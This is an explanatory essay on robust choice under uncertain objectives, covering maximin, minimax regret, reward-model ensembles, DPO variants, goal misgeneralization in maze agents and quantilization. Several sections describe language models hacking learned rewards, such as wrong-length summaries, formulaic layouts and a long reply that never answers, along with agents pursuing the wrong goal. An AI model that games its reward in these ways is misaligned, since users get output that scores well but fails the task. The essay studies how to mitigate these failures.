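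In a small group of reward models, CVaR can reduce to the minimum. With five equally weighted models, this happens for any tail below 20%, because the tail covers only part of the lowest-scoring model's weight. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as a default for small groups, because so few models give poor estimates of the skewness and higher-order features of the score distribution. But the variance is also hard to estimate. They put its typical error at 71% with five models, and reducing that to 10% would take about 200.

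More samples don't help if the posterior is wrong. In Brown and colleagues' grid test, the posterior depended on how often they assumed the demonstrator made mistakes. The cautious policy departed from the demonstration at one square when they allowed for occasional mistakes, but copied every move when they assumed a more reliable demonstrator. Choosing this error rate therefore affects the tail, even if the designer doesn't think of it as a decision about risk.

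### Who sets the level of caution?

Someone has to choose the setting for each of these rules. Brown and colleagues suggest matching it to the application. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object should treat it as a hazard, while a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern needs little caution. This advice is sensible, but the car's designer can't use it to choose between a tail of 5% and one of 1%.

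The soft-min's strength, k, is harder to interpret than a tail fraction because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the soft-min's choice as multiplying k by ten, while a tail fraction means the same thing at any scale. All five rules also still have the problem of comparing objectives with different zero points. If someone adds 20 to every u₃ score, as in the previous section, CVaR picks plan A for every tail fraction.

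A designer can look at the available tradeoffs before choosing one. Xu and Mannor's *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* gives a method for computing all the policies that make efficient tradeoffs between expected and worst-case performance, instead of one policy for one setting. Moving from plan A to plan B lowers the average by 1.4 points and raises the worst case by 13. Moving from B to plan C lowers the average by another 3.5 points and raises the worst case by only 1. These figures are easier to judge than a value of λ, although the averages still depend on the posterior.

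## Does a worst-case agent keep to its plan and try to learn?

The rules so far are each used once, to choose a policy before the system acts. Many systems instead replan as they act, applying the same rule in each new situation. An averaging agent can do this safely, because a policy that was best at the start remains best later. A maximin agent that replans may abandon its policy even though it has learned nothing about which objective is right. It may also prefer not to receive information, even when getting it would take no time or resources.

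### A change of mind

Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, s₀ and s₁. The system is equally likely to start in either state, and only its first reward counts. The admissible set contains r₀, r₁ and all their weighted averages.

| | First action in s₀ | Second action in s₀ | First action in s₁ | Second action in s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| r₁ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

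In s₀ the first action is better under every candidate, so only the choice in s₁ is difficult. A policy that always takes the first action in s₁ has an expected reward of 1/2 under r₀ and 0 under r₁. One that takes the second action half the time gets 1/4 under both, which is the highest expected reward any policy can guarantee. The second action protects against the worst case because it earns reward under r₁, the candidate that gives none in s₀.

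Now suppose the system reaches s₁ and solves the problem again. From there, taking the second action half the time has a worst-case value of −1/2, while the first action guarantees 0, so the system abandons its original plan and never takes the second action. Re-solving the problem in whichever state it reaches lowers its guarantee, measured from the beginning, from 1/4 to 0.

This happens because the worst reward depends on the starting state. From s₀ it is r₁, and from s₁ it is r₀. When we judge a policy from the beginning, the adversary has to pick one reward for both states. Re-solving in each state in effect lets the adversary pick again after seeing the state.

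A minimax-regret agent happens to keep to its plan in this example. Before reaching s₁, it plans to take the second action there half the time, and its plan is the same once it arrives. In other problems it changes its plan too, because the candidate objective that causes the most regret can also depend on the starting state.

### Committing to the plan or enlarging the set

The simplest remedy is to compute the policy once and follow it in every state. A designer who solves the linear program and installs the resulting policy does this automatically. Keeping to the plan is harder for a system that plans while it acts, because when it reaches s₁, the original plan looks bad by the system's own criterion.

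The other remedy is to enlarge the set until the worst reward can be chosen separately in each state. In the example, the larger set includes a reward that matches r₁ in s₀ and r₀ in s₁. The system can then work backwards from later states to earlier ones, and one policy is best from every starting state.

Enlarging the set makes the agent more cautious. Over the larger set, the policy with the insurance guarantees only −1/4, while always taking the first action guarantees 0, the best any policy can do. The agent now keeps to its plan, but only because it plans from the start to do what the re-solving agent ends up doing. It also guards against a combination of rewards that the designer had ruled out. If she trusts her original set and can make the system commit to a policy, she should prefer that to enlarging the set.

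### Paying to avoid free information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who has a single probability distribution, because she can use it to choose the best action for each case instead of one action for all cases. Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 2004 that Gamma-maximin, the worst-case rule over a set of distributions, can lead an agent to reject free evidence.

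Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give a simple case with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

Before the chooser learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is exactly 1/2, so the bet is worth 1 and she accepts it. If she learns that it is the first urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. She refuses the bet because its worst case is below zero. She would also refuse it if she learned that it was the second urn. Learning the urn leaves her with 0 instead of 1, so she would pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out.

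The same thing can happen when the uncertainty is about objectives. Suppose a robot will work in either the kitchen or the garden, with equal chance. Spraying a cleaning product scores 3 in one place and −1 in the other, and two candidate objectives differ on which is which. If the robot sprays without checking where it is, its expected score is 1 under both candidates. Once it sees where it is, spraying has a worst case of −1, so it does nothing and scores 0, which is worse by its own standard than spraying without looking.

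A chooser can avoid the problem by comparing whole plans before she learns anything. One such plan is to bet whichever urn it is, which is worth 1. Since she can always plan to ignore the information, having it cannot lower her best guarantee. But after learning which urn it is, she will want to refuse the bet, so planning in advance works only if she can bind herself to the plan.

Bradley and Steele don't think she can assume this. They think her options are the acts available now, and she has to predict her later choices as she would predict another person's. They compare her to Odysseus, who would most like to stay on board untied while he hears the sirens, but has himself tied to the mast because he knows he would jump. They also imagine a committee in which each member holds one of the distributions. Each member would want to know the urn if that member alone could decide about the bet.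 But if the committee judges the bet by the lowest estimate among its members, they all agree that it is better not to know.

Bradley and Steele favour replacing the rule with maximality, a permissive rule that rejects an option only if some alternative beats it under every distribution. After learning the urn, a chooser who follows maximality may either accept or refuse the bet. She can't predict which she will do, so the rule permits her to pay to avoid the information but never requires it. According to Bradley and Steele, earlier work shows that no other rule for sets of distributions does better on this point. The drawback for designers is that a system using maximality still needs some way to choose among the options the rule allows.

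### When learning about the objective pays

The examples of the urn and the robot's location involve facts about the world. Reliable information about the objective can't hurt a worst-case agent in this way, because it can only remove candidates. The guarantee therefore rises or stays the same.

Being able to learn about the objective often leaves the worst-case guarantee unchanged. For example, a system choosing among plans A, B and C from the first section's table might be able to ask whether u₃ is the right objective. If it is, plan C is best and scores 4, and if it isn't, plan A guarantees 9. Before the system knows the answer, its guarantee is 4 whether or not it asks, so a maximin agent wouldn't give up anything to ask. Under minimax regret the question is valuable, because it reduces the largest regret from plan B's 3 to zero.

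Savage made a similar objection to the worst-case rule in 1954. As Sadler (2015) explains in *Minimax and the value of information*, Savage's main concern was that someone who follows the rule might ignore even "extensive" information, and he suggested minimax regret instead. Giovanni Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw.

In some problems a maximin agent does gain by learning. In the earlier one-state example, where only one of two actions is rewarded, an agent that never sees its rewards can guarantee an expected total of

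1/(2(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor. An agent that sees its first reward earns 1/2 on average at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a total of

1/2 + γ/(1 − γ),

which is 1 + γ times as much. For a patient agent, seeing one reward almost doubles the guarantee.

This advantage disappears if the set also contains the average of the two rewards. Grand-Clément shows that it disappears for any convex, compact set. Such a set contains a least favourable reward, and even an agent that knew from the start that this was the true reward could not earn more than the maximin value.

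But learning is still the better policy. Suppose the agent tries one action at random and keeps it only if it earns at least 1/2. At γ = 0.9, its expected total is 5 under the average of the two original candidates and more than 5 under every other reward in the set, including 9.5 under each of the original two. Tossing a coin at every step has an expected total of 5 under all of them. The two policies therefore tie under maximin, and the coin would win if making the first observation reduced the total even slightly. Learning is clearly better under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 0.5 and the coin's is 5.

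A designer who uses maximin over a convex set therefore can't rely on the rule to make the system seek information. She can break ties in favour of policies that do better under other candidate objectives, but this works only when observing doesn't lower the worst-case value. Otherwise she has to use some other criterion to choose which questions the system asks.

### Letting regret choose the questions

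Regan and Boutilier tested regret as that criterion. Their system starts with upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state. It asks questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint between the bounds, so either answer halves the interval. The designer can rephrase such a question as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, so that the person answering doesn't have to think in numbers.

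They compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The first picks the reward with the widest interval. The second multiplies each interval's width by how often the current policy collects that reward, does the same for the rival policy that causes it the most regret, and picks the reward with the largest product. Asking about a reward that neither policy collects can't reduce the regret, however uncertain that reward is. For example, an interval of width 10 with a visit frequency of 0.1 has a product of 1, while an interval of width 2 with a frequency of 3 has a product of 6, so the second method asks about the narrower one.

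The first experiment used 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, and a simulated user answered every question correctly. When the weighted method chose the questions, regret-based policies reached a maximum regret of zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. They were close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served to prove it. The reward intervals still had 67.8 percent of their original total width at the end. Asking about the widest interval each time cut this to 15.6 percent but reduced regret more slowly. The weighted method never asked about most of the rewards and asked up to eight questions about a few important ones.

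Regan and Boutilier also ran both methods of choosing questions with maximin policies. These policies had much higher regret under the true reward. More surprisingly, except in the earliest stages, they also had lower worst-case values than the regret-based policies with weighted questions, even though maximin maximizes worst-case value. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to the regret method's more informative questions. Maximin weights the intervals only by its own cautious policy's visits, so it gives little weight to questions about a promising alternative that the policy currently avoids.

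The second experiment used the server-allocation problem mentioned earlier, which has 900 state-action pairs. The computed regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions. The regret method asked about 12 percent of the pairs, while maximin with weighted questions asked about 68 percent. The computed regret was only a lower bound, so it didn't prove that the policies were near-optimal. However, their regret under the simulation's true reward also fell almost to zero.

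These methods look only one question ahead. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) treats the choice of questions as part of the robust optimization problem, for both maximin and minimax regret. It covers questions fixed in advance and questions that depend on earlier answers, and reports better results than other approaches on synthetic data and on data from services for homeless people. *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (Vayanos, 2020) studies the general problem in which a decision-maker has to invest to observe something. In its solution method, the decision-maker prepares several candidate strategies in advance and picks the best one after the observation. One test elicited policymakers' preferences about kidney allocation.

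### Shrinking the set or shrinking the regret

Several recent methods try to shrink the admissible set instead of reducing regret directly. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) asks people to choose between a sure amount and a two-outcome lottery. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) adapts each paired choice to earlier answers so that the next answer shrinks the set significantly. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) finds the analytic centre of the remaining set, a point well away from all its boundaries, before each new question. A question that divides the set near this point removes a substantial part of it whatever the answer.

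Regan and Boutilier's results suggest that this approach asks about details that don't affect the decision, but those details may matter if the decision changes. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of available policies generally doesn't carry over to another, while an accurate estimate of the person's utility does. A system that stops asking once its regret reaches zero may have to start asking again when its options change.

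The same paper shows how to get a lasting guarantee from regret. Suppose the true utility is a list of nonnegative weights u, scaled to have length 1, and the system's estimate is û. If the available options include every such list, the best option under u is u itself, which scores 1. Acting on the estimate scores u · û, so the regret is

1 − u · û = ½‖u − û‖².

Reducing the largest regret to ε²/2 therefore puts the estimate within ε of the truth. For example, a largest regret of 0.005 means an error of at most 0.1. The paper also notes a practical drawback of the older regret methods, which bound the loss once the answers are in but give no advance limit on how many questions are needed to reach a chosen bound.

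Wrong answers are a more serious problem for both approaches. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes that people make no errors, although it describes a 2013 method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that tolerates a limited number of inconsistent answers. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) argues that minimax regret is too slow for real-time use and cannot handle contradictory answers. It fits weights to the answers by maximum likelihood instead, using a model in which people sometimes choose the worse option.

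*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does not use worst-case optimization. Its robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer should provide the most information about the reward. The method also allows for a person who ignores some feature of the movements when answering. A mistaken answer makes the true objective less probable but doesn't exclude it. But the designer has to supply prior probabilities for the candidates and a model of how people make mistakes.

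## What happened when systems were trained against their worst candidate reward?

Language models are a harder test of worst-case rules than small simulated problems, because developers already train them on learned rewards and see over-optimization. Training with several reward models has usually reduced over-optimization but not eliminated it. In some experiments, simply using the lowest reward from the set did worse than less pessimistic rules.

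To train a language model on human preferences, developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, so that the policy π maximizes

average score − β KL(π, π₀),

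where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, skips this training and returns the highest-scoring of n answers, as in the first section's example.

The candidate objectives come from an ensemble of reward models, which developers train on the same comparisons but with different random seeds. The seeds change the starting weights and the order of the data.

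### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Like Gao and colleagues before them, they used a "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human raters. It labelled the comparisons used to train five much smaller reward models. In one version, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels because human raters disagree at about that rate. They compared a single reward model with three ways of combining the ensemble's rewards: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

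The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The average, the minimum and the variance penalty all improved the final gold score, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with flipped ones. Only the average showed over-optimization, and this happened when labels were flipped.

Over-optimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The minimum-reward and variance-penalty methods reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

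Coste and colleagues took the minimum separately for each answer. Like the per-action minimum discussed earlier, this gives only a lower bound on the policy's worst-case value.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, also in 2023. They used human judgements about summaries and chatbot answers, along with a data set on whether one text supports another. For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models.

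These reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For example, the largest ones predicted people's choices between summaries 71.4 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 new answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Training a language model on one reward model made the reward models disagree more.

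Reward models that shared their pretraining shared more of their mistakes. The answers one model scored highest also got high scores from models with the same pretraining, but much lower scores from models with different pretraining. Ensembles of separately pretrained models therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single model. Using the minimum score across the ensemble worked less well than using the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation.

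None of these ensembles stopped reward hacking. Summaries were too short when models were trained for factual accuracy and too long when they were trained for quality. Chatbots overused formulaic layouts. In one example, every reward model in an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Taking the average or minimum score can't correct an error that all the members make.

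The studies use different ground truths, which may explain part of their disagreement. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's score is right by definition. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model and a separate language model as judges, but they also examined the outputs directly and could see faults that a shared score would miss.

Pretraining five networks takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one design in which the members share a network and differ only in their final layers, and another in which each member has its own low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapters protected better against reward hacking. But both designs start from one pretrained network, so they lack the diversity that helped most in the Google experiments.

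### Why averaging helps, and when it stops helping

If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the ideal policy makes that answer too likely, relative to correctly scored answers, by a factor of exp(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.2, so a developer who loosens the penalty to gain more reward needs a much more accurate reward model.

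*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) uses this formula to explain why ensembles work. It assumes that each reward model comes from an independent training run, that all scores are bounded, and that the average score over all possible runs equals the true reward. It proves that a language model trained on the average of n reward models then approaches the best achievable true reward as n grows, with a bound on the expected shortfall that shrinks like 1/√n. Going from five reward models to twenty would halve this bound.

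The theorem supports using the average, not the minimum. The minimum tends to fall as n grows, as in the earlier example of noisy copies. The theorem also assumes that errors cancel out, so it doesn't cover the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who work at Apple, leave such systematic errors to future work. They call ensembling a widely used practice, but they cite only research experiments for this, not descriptions of deployed systems.

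Disagreement within an ensemble can also determine how far the language model may move. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and found that they gave widely varying scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. Their method makes it more costly to change the probability of an answer when its score is uncertain. In the theoretical version, the policy maximizes the estimated reward subject to

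Σ σ²(y) (π(y) − π₀(y))² ≤ ε,

where σ²(y) is the variance of the score for answer y. A disputed answer therefore stays close to its original probability, whereas subtracting the variance from its score would make it rarer.

In an example with three possible answers, the worst answer has the least reliable score. A policy that ignores the uncertainty has a 39 percent chance of doing worse than choosing at random. Taking the variance into account reduces that chance to 0.15 percent. The variance-aware method is also provably never more likely than the ordinary one to do worse than the starting policy, provided the two limits on movement from that policy are suitably matched. The proof assumes that the errors for different answers are independent and normally distributed, with known variances.

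The main experiments compared 80 language models trained with the method to 80 trained without it, for each of several combinations of language model and reward. Results varied less from run to run with the method. This makes training more dependable but doesn't necessarily raise the average result. Low variance also does little to rule out an error that all the reward models share, because they will agree on it.

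### An adversary that has to fit the data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It inverts the formula for the ideal policy to find the reward for which a policy π would be ideal, which is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts π until these implied rewards predict which answers people preferred. DPO also over-optimizes, and can leave the model worse than it started, according to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026).

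A worst-case rule leads to a simple remedy. Instead of listing candidates, the designer can let an adversary choose any reward function but penalize it for fitting the comparisons badly. This is a version of the plausibility penalty described earlier, with the data taking the place of prior weights. Zhihan Liu and colleagues developed the method in 2024. The policy maximizes the lowest value, over all rewards r, of

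E_π[r] − E_b[r] − β KL(π, π₀) + η L(r).

L(r) is the usual training loss of a reward model, which is large when r contradicts the comparisons, and η controls how much a bad fit counts. E_b[r] is the average reward of some baseline, such as the preferred answers in the data. Without this term, the adversary could lower every score by the same amount without changing L(r), which depends only on differences between scores.

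The problem then simplifies in four steps:

1. The expression is concave in the policy and convex in the reward. Under the usual technical conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum therefore makes no difference, and the adversary can move first.
2. For any reward the adversary chooses, the best policy is the ideal one, so r equals β log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt.
3. Substituting this into the first three terms leaves −β E_b[log(π/π₀)], because the constants cancel.
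4. The constants cancel in L(r) too, which turns it into the DPO loss.

What remains is to minimize

η × (DPO loss) − β E_b[log π(y)].

The second term is the standard loss for imitating the baseline's answers. Training against the worst plausible reward therefore amounts to DPO with an added imitation loss, and it doesn't require computing the worst reward.

Suppose the language model starts with probabilities of 0.3 for a preferred answer, 0.3 for a rejected one and 0.4 for everything else. DPO's loss falls if the first two probabilities become 0.1 and 0.001, because the preferred answer is now a hundred times as likely as the rejected one. But answers that nobody compared now have almost 0.9 of the probability. The imitation loss discourages this, since it rises from 1.2 to 2.3 as the preferred answer's probability falls.

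Barla and colleagues note that this method is guaranteed to train a policy competitive with any policy whose answers the data cover well, but only if it uses a baseline that the data also cover well. They argue that this condition often fails in practice, for example when the answers come from proprietary models whose probabilities are unavailable.

Their own method, PEPO, uses an ensemble instead. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one DPO-style policy on each. An answer's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives it, after a correction that puts the members' implied rewards on a common zero point. To illustrate without the correction, suppose one member gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The minimums are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14, so the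 answer on which the members agree gains probability at the expense of the others.

Nobody can add up these minimums over every possible text, but the system can still sample correctly. It draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum for that answer divided by that member's probability for it. In the example, it accepts 70 percent of draws. Sampling takes longer when the members disagree more, so Barla and colleagues also use an approximation that combines the members one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

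For finite lists of prompts and answers, PEPO can provably compete with any policy that the data cover well, without knowing how the data were generated. In the reported experiments, it consistently improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also worked well at 34 billion. However, Coste and colleagues found that training on fewer comparisons produced worse reward models, so they gave every ensemble member the full set instead of splitting the data.

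### Regret against worst-case value

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the minimum is the wrong target for language models and that training should minimize the largest regret. Their admissible set contains every distribution over rewards within Wasserstein distance δ of a single learned reward. This distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. Since a policy's value depends only on average rewards, this is equivalent to letting the adversary change the scores of the possible answers to each prompt by a total of at most δ.

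Write r̂ᵢ for the learned score of answer i and πᵢ for its probability. The worst-case value is

Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ maxᵢ πᵢ,

because the adversary does most damage by lowering the score of the most likely answer. The largest regret is

δ + maxᵢ (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ.

Here the adversary raises the score of an answer that already looks good but has too little probability.

Suppose three answers have learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2.

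| Probabilities of the three answers | Average learned score | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Maximin picks the even split, and minimax regret picks the 75–25 split. The penalty in the worst-case value depends on the size of the largest probability, not on which answer has it. Maximin therefore uses the ranking to decide which answers to include, then gives them equal probability. Minimax regret gives more probability to answers with higher scores. Under both rules, the top answer is always given when δ is tiny, and all answers have nearly equal probabilities when δ is very large.

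Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks every answer correctly, the regret policy achieves at least as much true reward as the maximin policy. This condition usually fails when over-optimization is severe, as it does in the three-answer example from the first section. If the true scores in the table were 2, 3 and 0, the even split would do better than the regret policy.

#### Training with a regret bonus

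Their algorithm modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The regret version first adds a bonus to the scores. The largest bonuses go to answers with a high score and a low probability, which keeps the language model from concentrating its probability on one answer. One variant gives the whole bonus to a single answer, and a softer one divides it among the group. The budget δ can also grow as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model becomes less reliable with distance.

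The language model had 0.5 billion parameters and was trained with a learned reward that agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7 percent of comparisons. The scores below are improvements over the starting model, averaged over five runs. The gold score is the highest each method reached, and the training score is from the same point in training.

| Method | Peak gold score | Training score at that point |
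|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, bonus for one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The worst-case method came last, below even the methods with no protection against a wrong reward. Its training score was about the same as that of the best regret method, but its gold score was little more than half as high. This agrees with the theory that the worst-case method discards useful information from the ranking.

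Wang and colleagues ran this comparison of their own method, and several choices may have favoured it. They tried many settings for the regret method and used the gold model to help choose among them. Softening the bonus and letting the budget grow both mattered, since the version that gave the bonus to one answer scored below ordinary GRPO. Reporting each method's peak also assumes someone can tell when to stop training, which requires the gold score.

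The ensemble results conflict with those of Coste and colleagues, whose ensembles beat a single reward model. But Wang and colleagues built their ensembles from five small networks of different designs, while the other methods used a larger reward model. They also trained every method without a KL penalty, which Coste and colleagues needed to eliminate over-optimization in reinforcement learning.

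The advantage of regret depended on the quality of the learned reward. Wang and colleagues found that the methods performed much more alike with a reward that agreed with the gold model 95.2 percent of the time than with one that agreed 73.6 percent of the time. Over-optimization was also more severe with the less accurate reward.

### Mazes chosen to expose the wrong goal

Minimax regret has also helped with goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it. For example, a mouse in a simulated maze gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. The mouse may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, the mouse still runs skilfully to the corner.

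*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversary that chooses mazes rather than rewards, so the designer's reward has to be right even in unusual mazes. This differs from the rest of the problem of uncertain objectives, but the argument for regret is similar.

Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese, which is in the corner in all but one maze in a thousand, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average reward, so ordinary training may never correct it. But in the unusual mazes its regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, can be close to 1, so an adversary that maximizes regret will keep presenting those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training stops within ε of the best average reward, and the unusual mazes make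 up no more than ε of the total, the resulting policy may pursue the wrong goal. They also prove that if training gets within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret, the policy is within ε of the best for any mix of mazes, provided it can see the whole maze.

Maximizing the worst-case value doesn't provide the same protection as minimizing the worst-case regret. If some mazes wall the cheese off completely, every policy scores zero in them. An adversary that minimizes the score can keep choosing those mazes, and the mouse learns nothing from them. A regret-maximizing adversary avoids them because every policy has zero regret there.

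The experiments covered three maze tasks: finding cheese in a corner, finding cheese that usually lies on a dish, and using keys to open chests. The share of revealing mazes, in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, ranged from 0.001 to 10 percent. In the corner and key tasks, ordinary training taught the wrong goal until about 10 percent of mazes were revealing. In the dish task, 1 percent was enough to teach the right goal.

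The regret methods keep a stock of mazes in which the current policy seems to have the most regret. One method only reuses mazes it has already drawn, while a more advanced one also randomly changes them. In the corner task, every regret method learned the right goal when 1 percent of mazes were revealing. The advanced method succeeded in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best score for each maze.

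Without that information, the method estimated the best possible score from the highest one the system had reached so far. This worked badly in the key task. The revealing mazes had many keys and few chests, and the system rarely found a good route through them by chance. Its highest score was therefore below the best possible one, which made the method underestimate regret. The adversary therefore turned to other mazes, and the advanced method did worse than ordinary training.

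## Can a strong optimizer find actions that every candidate wrongly approves?

A strong optimizer can find such actions unless the admissible set meets a condition that is hard to check. This happened on a small scale in the language-model experiments, where taking the lowest of several rewards couldn't correct a mistake that all the reward models made. A stronger optimizer searches through more actions, so it is more likely to find such a mistake.

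Write u* for the true objective and m(π) for the worst-case value of policy π. The guarantee has three cases:

- If u* is in the admissible set, then u*(π) ≥ m(π).
- If some candidate is within ε of u* on every policy, then u*(π) ≥ m(π) − ε.
- Otherwise, the worst-case value alone implies nothing about u*(π).

The "on every policy" requirement is difficult because a designer can compare a candidate with her own judgement only on behaviour she has seen. A candidate that is never off by more than 0.1 on that behaviour may be off by 1,000 on a policy nobody has tried.

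The second condition is stricter than safety requires, because only overrating is dangerous and the candidate that avoids it can differ from policy to policy. The true value falls below m(π) − ε exactly when every candidate overrates π by more than ε. A worst-case agent is therefore safe if, for each policy it might choose, at least one candidate doesn't overrate that policy by much.

### Independent and shared mistakes

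Suppose a system may take only actions that all five of its candidates approve, and each candidate wrongly approves 1 percent of bad actions. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five approve a given bad action is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But among a trillion bad actions, about a hundred would still pass.

Adding candidates solves this problem as long as their errors stay independent. Each new candidate divides the number of bad actions that pass by a hundred, so with seven candidates there is only about a 1 percent chance that any of the trillion passes. Longer plans require relatively few extra candidates. With fifty steps and ten options at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible plans, and 26 candidates would keep the chance at about 1 percent.

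Now suppose that all the candidates share a tenth of their errors. One bad action in a thousand then passes, or a billion in a trillion, however many candidates the designer adds. Even if the candidates shared only one error in a million, ten thousand of the trillion bad actions would pass. These rates are invented, but reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share far more than one error in a million.

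A bad action can pass without the system taking it. If there are also a trillion good actions that every candidate approves, a system that picks an approved action at random will pick a bad one only about once in a thousand times. But a maximin agent picks the action with the highest worst-case score, and an action is more likely to have that score if every candidate overrates it.

### Choosing at random from trusted behaviour

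Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, which puts some of the randomness back. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as what human traders do. It ranks these actions by the proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

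A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. For any nonnegative cost, its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose that one time in a billion, people take an action that every candidate wrongly approves. A quantilizer with q = 1 percent takes one at most once in ten million times, no matter how highly such actions score.

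Quantilization is also a worst-case rule. Let the admissible set contain every objective that the proxy overrates by at most k on average over the base distribution. An adversary does the most damage by concentrating all the overrating on the actions whose probability has risen most, so the quantilizer's worst-case value is

(average proxy score of the top fraction q) − k/q.

For example, the proxy for the text generator in the first section overrates only the third answer, by 0.24. The generator gives that answer 2 percent of the time, so k is 0.02 × 0.24 = 0.0048.

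| Fraction kept (q) | Average proxy score | Worst-case value | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (always the third answer) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 51% (the first and third answers) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 100% (normal output) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Keeping 51 percent gives both the best worst-case value and the best true result. Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee for this kind of set, according to *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019). An agent that subtracts a penalty for unusual actions and then maximizes tends to settle on one fixed action, and the adversary can place the whole loss on that action.

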